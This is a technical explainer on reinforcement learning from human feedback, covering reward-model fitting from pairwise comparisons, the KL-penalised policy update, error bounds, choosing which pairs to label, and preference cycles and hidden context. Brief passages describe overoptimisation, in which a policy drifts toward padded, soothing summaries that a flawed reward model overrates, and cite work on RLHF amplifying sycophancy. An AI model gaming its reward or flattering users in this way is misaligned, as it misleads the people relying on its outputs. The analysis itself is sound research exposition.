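# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: learning a reward from preferences, optimising a policy against it, and what the statistical guarantees cover

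## The two stages and how the result is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system towards behaviour that people can recognise as good but cannot easily write down as a rule. It has two stages. First, people compare the system's outputs, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives higher scores to the outputs people tend to choose. Second, developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to adjust the system so that its outputs score higher. Before these two stages, developers usually train a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote.

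The idea is older than language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. Agents were already learning from human ratings and rankings in the early 2010s, mostly on small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the approach to deep neural networks. They trained simulated robots and Atari players without showing them the task's reward, using human judgements on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

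Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. For continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. Summarising worked less well, because after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked the result, perhaps because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and supervised the labelers more closely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to a wide range of instructions. Labelers preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter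 model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

In 2026, learned preference rewards are used mainly for open-ended requests. For mathematics and logic, rewards from rules or automatic verifiers dominate, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds a third source of reward, in which a language model grades a response against a rubric of explicit criteria. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) regard checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since a verifier rarely captures helpfulness, tone or safety.

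### One post through the pipeline

Stiennon and colleagues print a short Reddit post in which a man of twenty asks for tips on his first ever date. He is nervous, and he and the girl will cycle to the beach the next day. The task is to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens, the word fragments that make up a language model's input and output. Below, *x* denotes a prompt, such as this post, and *y* denotes a response to it.

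The developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they take a model trained to predict the next token in a large body of text and train it further on summaries written by the posts' authors. The fine-tuned model is a policy π, which gives a probability distribution π(y | x) over all possible responses y to each prompt x. Because the model generates one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, π_ref.

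Next, a labeler reads the post and chooses between two candidate summaries. One in the paper mentions a girl the writer met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. Another mentions the first date, the cycling and the writer's nerves. Suppose the labeler chooses the second.

To turn such choices into a score, the theory supposes that each response has a true reward r*(x, y), a number that nobody observes. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects this number to the choices:

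P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference of zero into a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the difference grows. The reward difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a person will choose the first response. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings, which gives an estimate of the probability that one will beat the other.

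The reward model, r̂, is the fitted estimate of r*. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Suppose it gives the first summary 0.4 and the second 1.2. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a labeler picks the second. Fitting by maximum likelihood means adjusting r̂ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the labeler picked the second summary, the adjustment moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeler picked the first, it moves them closer together, and the push is more than twice as strong because the model had given that outcome a probability of only 31%.

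A score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, because the formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding any constant to all the scores for that prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues chose to shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average zero.

The last step is the policy update, and it needs no new human labels. The policy writes a fresh summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes summaries that score better than expected more probable and the others less so. All three of the language-model papers above use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The quantity it maximises also contains a deduction:

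R(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

The fraction in brackets is a density ratio, the probability of a response under one policy divided by its probability under another. If training has made a certain summary twenty times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3, and with a penalty weight β of 0.1 the summary loses 0.3 from its score. Averaged over the responses that the trained policy itself produces, the log ratio becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

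The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref is KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], where the expectation is over prompts x from the prompt distribution and responses y from π.

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy would rarely write. Stiennon and colleagues say it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

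Ouyang and colleagues ran the same sequence for InstructGPT, with about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers can repeat the last two stages, collecting comparisons of the new policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model to them. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons, though, were of outputs from the supervised models.

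### Why a whole response counts as one action

Reinforcement learning usually deals with an agent that acts many times, where each action changes the situation it faces next. A robot that leans too far forward now has fewer good moves a moment later. RLHF for language models mostly drops this structure. A prompt arrives, the model responds, the reward model scores the complete response, and the episode is over. The next prompt does not depend on the last response. This is a contextual bandit: the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward. (The name comes from slot machines, the "one-armed bandits".)

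The simplification suits the data, because a labeler who picks the second beach summary judges the whole text without indicating which words led to the choice. The model also has no unknown environment to learn about as it writes, since adding a token simply produces the same text with one more token. PPO still works through the response token by token as a matter of computation, but most of the statistical theory treats a response as a single choice from a very large set. The bandit formulation also treats prompts as independent, so it leaves out any effect of a response on later turns of a conversation.

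Christiano and colleagues could not simplify in this way. Their agents acted over long stretches of time, and watching whole episodes would have cost far too much labour. They showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and gave the reward model the job of scoring every step within a clip. For clips A and B their formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( sum of r̂ over the steps of A − sum of r̂ over the steps of B ).

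The same Bradley–Terry model applies, with the sum of a clip's step scores in place of a single score. Scoring each step lets the reinforcement-learning algorithm add up rewards over an episode much longer than any clip. However, two clips generally begin from different situations, so one may look better partly because it started from a better one. This problem does not arise when comparing two summaries of the same post.

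### Value, regret and win rates

The natural measure of a policy is the average true reward of its responses, its policy value:

J(π) = E[ r*(x, y) ], with x from the prompt distribution and y from π.

Replacing r* with r̂ gives Ĵ(π), the value under the reward model. Developers can estimate Ĵ as precisely as they like by sampling more responses, but they care about J, which they cannot compute.

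Theorems about RLHF mostly concern regret, J(π°) − J(π), where π° is the best policy or another policy named for comparison. The arbitrary constants in the reward cancel in this difference, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes every policy's value equally.

Experiments instead measure the win rate, which is how often people prefer a policy's outputs to those of a fixed competitor. Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries as the competitor. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. Part of the gain came from the tuned policies writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference for the tuned models by about 5%, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won roughly 65% of its comparisons.

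Win rate and value can rank two policies differently, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. If a policy's response has a reward 0.5 higher than its competitor's on nine prompts out of ten and 6 lower on the tenth, it wins about 56% of comparisons, yet its average reward is 0.15 lower. The probability of winning on any prompt can't fall below zero, so a disastrous answer lowers the win rate hardly more than a clearly worse one does. Neither a low-regret guarantee nor a high win rate therefore implies the other.

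The win rate also depends on whose judgement it records. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose choices trained it, because success may show only that the model has learned those labelers' habits. The InstructGPT results are somewhat reassuring, since labelers who had produced none of the model's training data preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. However, Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, had labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so any true reward behind the training judgements differed slightly from the one behind the evaluations.

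### Where error enters

Regret can come from four places, and the first is the preference model. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone's choices reflect one reward function, r*. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The model is probabilistic, so it predicts some disagreement, especially when two responses are similar in quality. But if two labelers want different things from a summary, no single r* describes both of them, however many comparisons are collected.

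The second problem is that, even if the formula is right, r̂ is estimated from a limited number of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues isolated this problem by replacing people with an automatic labeler that always chose the text that a known sentiment classifier scored higher. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, training on the fitted reward did nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score. This is encouraging, but the case was unusually easy because human labelers are far less consistent.

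The third is distribution shift, which means that the responses the reward model later scores differ from those developers fitted it on. Suppose that one in a thousand of the compared summaries is padded with soothing phrases, and that the reward model overrates such summaries by 3 points. This adds 0.003 to the average error on the comparison data, which a test on similar data would hardly detect. If training then changes the policy until half of its summaries have the padding, the density ratio for such summaries is 500 and they add 1.5 to the average error. The reward model has not changed, but training has moved the policy towards padded summaries because they score highly. Ziegler and colleagues foresaw this problem and tried collecting fresh labels as the policy changed. On Reddit summaries, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained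 only on the original model's outputs. On the simpler style tasks, the fresh labels made no clear difference.

The last source of regret is imperfect optimisation. PPO works from samples and stops after a finite number of updates, so the policy it returns may not maximise the stated objective, and a theorem about the exact maximiser may not apply to it. This would cause some regret even if r̂ were equal to r*. When r̂ is wrong, stopping early can help, because continued training can lead to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

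## Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model

Before fitting the reward model, developers choose which models generate the responses, whether people compare two responses or rank several, how many people judge each item, and which pairs to ask about.

### Choosing responses and labelers

The most direct source of responses is the model that the developers are about to train, since the reward model will soon have to score responses like these. But one model's answers to a prompt may be so similar that a labeler struggles to choose between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, therefore recommends four to eight responses per prompt, from several models and at several sampling temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). Too wide a range of quality is also unhelpful, because people will nearly always reject a very weak model's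 response, and such a predictable choice adds little information.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts and took at most 200 from any one customer, which keeps a few heavy users from dominating the data. They then asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and the labeler reads each response only once.

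Some projects record more than which response a person prefers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns assistants that remember facts about their users, also measured how strong each preference was, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected a preference together with labels for whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed.

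*PrivacyAlign* had between two and six people judge each training prompt, with an average of 2.47. The handbook suggests three per pair, at a cost of $2 to $5 per comparison. If all labelers follow the same Bradley–Terry model, a second label on a pair only measures the same reward difference again, so for fitting alone it is usually better to spread a fixed budget over more pairs. Developers still need some repeated labels to tell how far people agree and which labelers are careless.

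### How often labelers agree

The 73% agreement among the InstructGPT labelers was similar to that in two other groups. A separate group of labelers, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues agreed among themselves 73% of the time when comparing summaries.

If two labelers each independently pick the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p were the same for every pair of responses, 73% agreement would mean that p is about 84%, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.65. In practice, p is close to 50% for some pairs and close to 100% for others. We also can't tell from the agreement rate whether people disagree because they judge carelessly or because they value different things.

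Part of the disagreement is probably inconsistency within each person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same items again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 comparisons, which is compatible with chance, while in the other 46 they repeated it 74% of the time. The sample is small, but the researchers found slight preferences unreliable enough to exclude them when testing models.

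How often labels agree also depends on the kind of question. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, language models and people relabelled a set of preferences that humans had already checked. The new labels matched the old ones for 87% of the uncontroversial preferences and 77% of the more subjective ones.

A reward model trained on one group's labels predicts another group's choices fairly well, at least within one project. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. All the labelers worked for the same company under the same instructions, so the small gap is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

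### From choices to a loss function

Let y⁺ denote the response that a labeler chose and y⁻ the one the labeler rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward function r gives this choice the probability σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

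ℓ(r) = − Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ).

The two beach-date summaries have scores of 0.4 and 1.2, so their comparison adds 0.37 to the loss if the labeler picks the second summary and 1.17 if the labeler picks the first. The magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the summary the labeler rejected, so a less expected choice changes the scores more.

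To analyse this loss, theorists usually assume that the reward is linear in a fixed list of features:

r_θ(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a vector of d numbers that describes the prompt and response, and θ holds one weight for each number. In practice φ is the last internal representation a language model computes before its output layer. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey lists d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

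If v = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) is the difference between the features of two responses, the probability that a labeler prefers y₁ is σ(θ · v). This is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome, with v as the explanatory variable. It has no intercept, because swapping the two responses has to swap their probabilities. The loss is convex in θ, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

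The loss may still have no minimum at any finite θ. If the chosen response has more of some feature in every comparison, a larger weight on that feature always makes the data more probable, so the weight grows without limit. Theorists avoid this by bounding the length of θ, while practitioners stop training early. The handbook advises a single pass through the data.

### What comparisons cannot identify

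Since v contains only differences, any feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. The reward therefore still has an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a score of 2 on one prompt is not evidence of a better response than a score of 1 on another. Subtracting a single number from every score, as Stiennon and colleagues did, sets the overall level but leaves the constants for individual prompts undetermined.

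Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) found that such comparisons usually made learning more efficient. But their labels came from existing reward models, which score every response to every prompt on one scale. A person may have no clear answer when asked whether a summary of a dating post is better than an explanation of a tax rule.

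The Bradley–Terry model measures reward differences relative to the noise in labelers' choices, so more consistent choices produce larger fitted differences. Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the true reward, because doubling every labeler's consistency and halving every true reward would leave the probability of each choice unchanged.

Filtering the data also changes the scale. The handbook tells developers to discard pairs on which fewer than 70% of labelers agree. With three labelers, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs remain. If each labeler independently prefers the first response with probability p, the odds that a remaining pair favours it are p³ to (1 − p)³. The log-odds are three times those for a single labeler, so the fitted reward differences are three times too large. The ordering of responses is still right, but a KL penalty with the same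 weight β restrains the policy only a third as much.

The comparisons may also leave some directions of θ undetermined. If no two responses being compared ever differ in politeness, the weight on politeness can take any value. The usual remedy is to require the components of θ to sum to zero. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) show in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this may not be enough. In their example, the first two of three features depend only on the prompt, so comparisons identify only the third weight. The constraint then fixes the sum of the first two weights, but one can still increase by any amount if the other decreases by the same amount.

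### Which pairs are worth asking about

Fisher information measures how sharply an observation narrows down an unknown parameter. For one comparison it is a matrix,

I = p(1 − p) v vᵀ, where p = σ(θ · v).

The factor v vᵀ gives the direction and size of the feature difference v between the two responses. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the labeler's choice, which is largest at p = 1/2 and falls towards zero as the choice becomes certain. Information from independent comparisons adds up, so for a given v we can calculate how many comparisons with a lopsided p provide as much information as one with p = 1/2.

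| Reward difference | Chance of the likelier choice | p(1 − p) | Comparisons worth one even comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

Shen and colleagues compare the lopsided case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. The champion will win whether the gap in skill is large or enormous, so the result hardly helps measure it.

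A good set of comparisons needs uncertain outcomes and feature differences that point in many directions. Choosing the most even pairs is therefore not enough. Two identical summaries make a perfectly even pair, but their feature difference v is zero, so the answer provides no information.

D-optimal design combines these two requirements in one number, the determinant of the summed information matrix, and picks the set of pairs that maximises it. After fitting, the uncertainty about θ is roughly an ellipsoid whose volume is inversely proportional to the square root of this determinant, so a D-optimal set minimises that volume. Suppose that summaries differ in only two features, detail and warmth, and that the developers can collect 100 nearly even comparisons, each varying one feature by one unit. If all 100 vary detail, the determinant is zero and the weight on warmth remains unknown. A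 split of 90 to 10 gives a determinant of 56, and an equal split gives 156, which makes the area of the uncertainty ellipse 40% smaller.

The theory also gives a worst-case guarantee. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960, which concerns the simpler criterion without the factor p(1 − p). Under a D-optimal design, the scaled uncertainty vᵀV⁻¹v, where V is the average of v vᵀ over the design, is at most d for every candidate v. No design can give a lower maximum, because the average of this quantity over the chosen pairs is always exactly d. The theorem covers only the candidates in the pool, so it does not limit the uncertainty about responses written after the developers made their selection.

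The full criterion is circular because p depends on θ, which the comparisons are supposed to reveal. To deal with this, Liu and colleagues fit θ to the labels so far, use the estimate to find the pair that would raise the determinant most, ask a labeler to compare that pair, and fit θ again. If A is the information matrix so far, the best next pair is the one with the largest p(1 − p) vᵀA⁻¹v. The factor vᵀA⁻¹v is the current variance of the estimated reward difference, so the rule favours pairs where both the labeler's choice and the estimated reward difference are uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove that with enough labels this procedure becomes as accurate as a D-optimal design chosen with full knowledge of θ. Some earlier methods left out p(1 − p) to avoid the circularity and have no such guarantee.

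Liu and colleagues also let the procedure choose the labeler. Each labeler has a reliability b, which multiplies the reward difference inside σ, and the information in a comparison becomes b² p(1 − p) v vᵀ. The most reliable labeler is not always the most informative. For a reward difference of 1, the factor b² p(1 − p) is 0.20 at b = 1, rises to 0.44 at b = 2.4 and drops to 0.005 at b = 10. A labeler who never errs reveals which response is better but not by how much, because the size of the gap is inferred from how often labelers err. Liu and colleagues infer that developers should not leave legal questions to lawyers alone. This goes somewhat beyond the theorem, which assumes that all labelers share one true reward and that their reliabilities are known.

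Shen and colleagues tested D-optimal selection on neural reward models, using prompts from two public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness and responses from three language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They compared eight selection rules, including one that picks the pairs with the smallest predicted difference in reward and one that picks those with the largest. The reward model was a small network, and they applied the linear formulas to the features in its last layer. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the two D-optimal rules ranked new responses more accurately for the same number of labels, and their results varied less between runs. Labeling in small batches and retraining after each one helped further. Since reward models supplied all the labels, the experiment leaves out most of the inconsistency of human labelers.

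### How far the fitted weights can be from the true ones

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. They assume that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is exactly θ* · φ(x, y) for known features φ. The assumption that the true reward belongs to the class being fitted is called realisability. Their Lemma 3.1 holds for any λ > 0 and says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

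‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features.
- δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.
- B is the greatest allowed length of θ, and L, which enters through γ, is the greatest length of any feature vector φ(x, y).
- Σ is the average of v vᵀ over the compared pairs, and I is the identity matrix.
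- C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and whose value the lemma leaves open.
- γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)).

The most important part is the norm on the left, where ‖e‖_M means √(eᵀMe) for a vector e and a matrix M. If λ is negligible, the square of the left side is the average of ((θ̂ − θ*) · v)² over the compared pairs, so the lemma bounds the root-mean-square error in the reward differences *between responses that people actually compared*. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

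Errors in a direction that the data never contain add nothing to this average. The term with λ does count them, but only as λ times their square. Since the right side allows λB², the inequality limits these errors only to the order of B, which the bound on the length of θ already guaranteed. The average also gives little weight to errors on rare features. If one compared pair in a thousand includes a padded summary like those described earlier, overrating it by 3 points adds only 0.009 to the mean squared error, so the root-mean-square error can be below 0.1 while the model is badly wrong about padding. A theorem about regret therefore needs a further assumption about coverage, meaning how well the compared responses represent those of the policy in question.

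γ enters the bound through the curvature of the loss. At the true θ*, the slope of the average loss would be zero with unlimited data. With n labels it is random noise of size about √(d/n), because each of the d directions contributes some. The estimate θ̂ minimises the loss, and its distance from θ* is at most the noise divided by the curvature. That curvature is the average of p(1 − p) v vᵀ, the Fisher information again. To get a simple bound, Zhu and colleagues replace every p(1 − p) with its smallest possible value, γ.

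The factor 1/γ from this replacement can be large. At LB = 5, exp(5) is 148.4, so 1/γ is about 150. The lemma as printed also understates this factor. Two feature vectors of length L can differ by a vector of length 2L, so a reward difference can be as large as 2LB, and the proof uses 2LB in the formula for γ. With 2LB, 1/γ is about 22,000 at LB = 5.

For a reward model with 4,096 features, if C were 1 and we ignored the small terms, the bound would fall below one unit of reward only when n exceeded d/γ². That would take 93 million comparisons with the printed γ and 2 trillion with the γ from the proof. If the two responses in every comparison were equally likely to be preferred, γ would be 1/4 and about 66,000 comparisons would be enough.

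Actual comparisons are much closer to the favourable case. Two labelers who share the same probabilities disagree on a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is half the rate of disagreement. For the InstructGPT labelers, that average is about 0.14, twenty times the printed γ. The lemma is good evidence that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in the directions that the data cover, but it is not a reliable way to estimate how many comparisons a project needs.

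Liu and colleagues have a version of Lemma 3.1 that keeps each p(1 − p) inside the norm, so lopsided comparisons count for less. It also allows pairs to be chosen based on earlier labels, whereas Lemma 3.1 takes the set of pairs as given. But it adds a logarithmic factor and two constants of unknown size.

### Rankings of more than two responses

The Plackett–Luce model is the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeler picks the best of the K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the responses still available. For three summaries with rewards of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34.

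Developers can maximise this full likelihood or split each ranking into pairs and use the ordinary pairwise loss, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Splitting treats the pairs as separate judgements, although they come from the same ranking. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but in the example with three summaries, independent pairwise choices would produce one 19% of the time.

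Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true θ as the number of rankings grows, and that the full likelihood is more accurate in the limit. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error for both K = 4 and K = 9, with a larger advantage at K = 9. Their finite-sample bounds, however, favour splitting. The bound for the full likelihood grows with K² and contains a much smaller γ, exp(−4LB), while the bound for splitting has no such growth. They attribute the dependence on K to a loose analysis, and the simulations support this explanation.

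Splitting rankings into pairs requires only the pairwise probabilities to be right, an advantage these results do not reflect because they assume the Plackett–Luce model throughout. If people rank in some other way, for instance by first rejecting the worst response, the full likelihood may be wrong even when the pairwise probabilities are right. Long rankings are also hard to produce. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options, while the longest InstructGPT rankings had nine.

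In both theorems n counts rankings, so 36 pairs from one ranking do not count as 36 separate comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues saw this in practice when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each response could take part in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from a ranking into one update and dividing their loss by the number of pairs. This also took less computation, because the model processed each response only once.

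### Training the features along with the score

Everything so far about γ, Fisher information and logistic regression assumes fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, not just the layer that outputs the score. The InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion parameters, all trainable, and learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts. If d is the number of trained parameters, d/n is close to 200,000 and the bound is vacuous.

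Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to nonlinear rewards whose first and second derivatives are bounded. This adds an error term that depends on the second derivative, which measures how much the features change as the parameters move. The term does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open whether it can be removed. The loss is also no longer convex in general, so training may stop at parameters that do not minimise it.

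With unlimited data, the true reward function still minimises the expected loss, because any reward function that predicts different probabilities for the compared pairs has a higher expected loss. This weaker result supports using the loss for neural networks, but it gives no rate of convergence and, like the lemma, covers only the kinds of pairs that people compared.

Trained features also complicate the choice of pairs, because a pair that was informative may become redundant as the features change. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks. Shen and colleagues suspect that the linear formulas worked in their experiment because a language model's representations are already close to linear in the reward. Keeping the features fixed would make the formulas exact, but if the true reward is not linear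 in those features, realisability fails and more comparisons will not remove the resulting bias.

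## When people do not choose as the fitted model assumes

The error bounds of Zhu and colleagues assume that labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, more comparisons bring the fitted reward closer to a reward other than the true one. To separate this problem from estimation error, suppose for now that developers have unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

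### What the model requires of the choices

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between two scores, so the log-odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the log-odds are 0.405 for each pair. The model then requires log-odds of 0.81 for A over C, meaning 69% of people prefer A. If only 60% do, no set of scores reproduces all three percentages, although it is easy to find scores that rank the responses correctly.

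In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that the model holds exactly when the same preference probabilities could arise from drawing the winner and the loser of each comparison independently, each from its own distribution for that prompt. They warn that this is doubtful when, for example, someone wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

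When people do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the usual loss gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, as measured by KL divergence averaged over pairs in proportion to how often people compared them. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 when the data followed the model and 0.066 when they did not. The fitted scores were about equally close to their target in both cases, so the larger error came mainly from the mismatch between the model and the data.

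The fitted scores also have a simpler property. Let p(a, b) be the fraction of people who prefer response a to b, and w(a, b) the share of comparisons that involve this pair. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for the score of a gives

Σ_b w(a, b) [ p(a, b) − σ( r̂(a) − r̂(b) ) ] = 0.

The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for every response, even if it is wrong about each pair.

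### Preferences that form a cycle

Preferences pooled across people can be cyclic even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that a single person can also have cyclic preferences when different qualities decide different comparisons.

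If people compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons and all three get the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, but the real split is two to one. If instead 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and only 10% between C and A, the equation above gives scores of 0.37 for A, 0 for B and −0.37 for C. The model then predicts that 68% of people prefer A to C, but 67% actually prefer C to A. The ranking depends on which pair the developers choose least often, even though people's preferences stay the same. C comes first if the rare pair is B and C, and B comes first if it is A and B.

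*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a related case with two groups of two responses. Direct comparisons between the groups favour one group on average, but the fitted reward gives the other group the higher mean score.

How often cycles occur is less clear. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair of responses if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that if at least three labelers each rank all the responses at random, with some rankings more likely than others, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But this shows only that a very large set of responses almost certainly contains a cycle somewhere. Three people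 who rank three responses completely at random produce a cycle only one time in 18, and real labelers should do so less often because they agree about most obvious differences in quality.

### Labelers who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a labeler's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, most obviously the labeler's identity. In its hypothetical example, an assistant advises school students on college admissions. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

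For example, suppose response A leaves out the grant and response B explains it. Because A is shorter, 60% of students gain 1 unit of utility from A over B, while the other 40% lose 5. If every student picks the response that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted score is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But A's average utility is 1.4 units lower than B's, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

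A better fitting method would not help. If the 60% gained 5 and the 40% lost 1, the comparisons would be the same, but A would be better by 2.6 on average. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many it has.

Noise in people's choices can help here. If each student chose according to a Bradley–Terry model with these utilities, the students with only 1 unit at stake would often pick B. A would then win 44% of the time, and the fitted score would favour B by 0.24, which is the right direction though only a sixth of the right size. But if everyone were about 1.6 times as consistent, A would win again. In a similar example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people have a noisy preference of size 1 for an option and the other 30% dislike it. The fit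 favours the option however strong the dislike is.

It is a mistake to read the fitted reward as an estimate of average utility. Average utility is also only one possible standard. It assumes that we can measure different people's gains and losses on one scale, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

What the fit does reflect is the Borda count. This is a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others:

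BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all responses b.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts. The equation for total wins requires the number of wins the model predicts for each response to match the actual number. With equal sampling, a response's predicted wins increase with its score, so a response with more wins gets a higher score.

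The Borda count can also be written as the average, over people, of the percentile at which each person ranks a response among all the responses. A student for whom the grant information moves a response from the 50th to the 90th percentile has the same influence whether the information saves them five minutes or pays for their degree. The Borda count also gives labelers a reason to misreport. Someone who wants A to win can lower the score of its closest rival by marking the rival worse than responses they like less.

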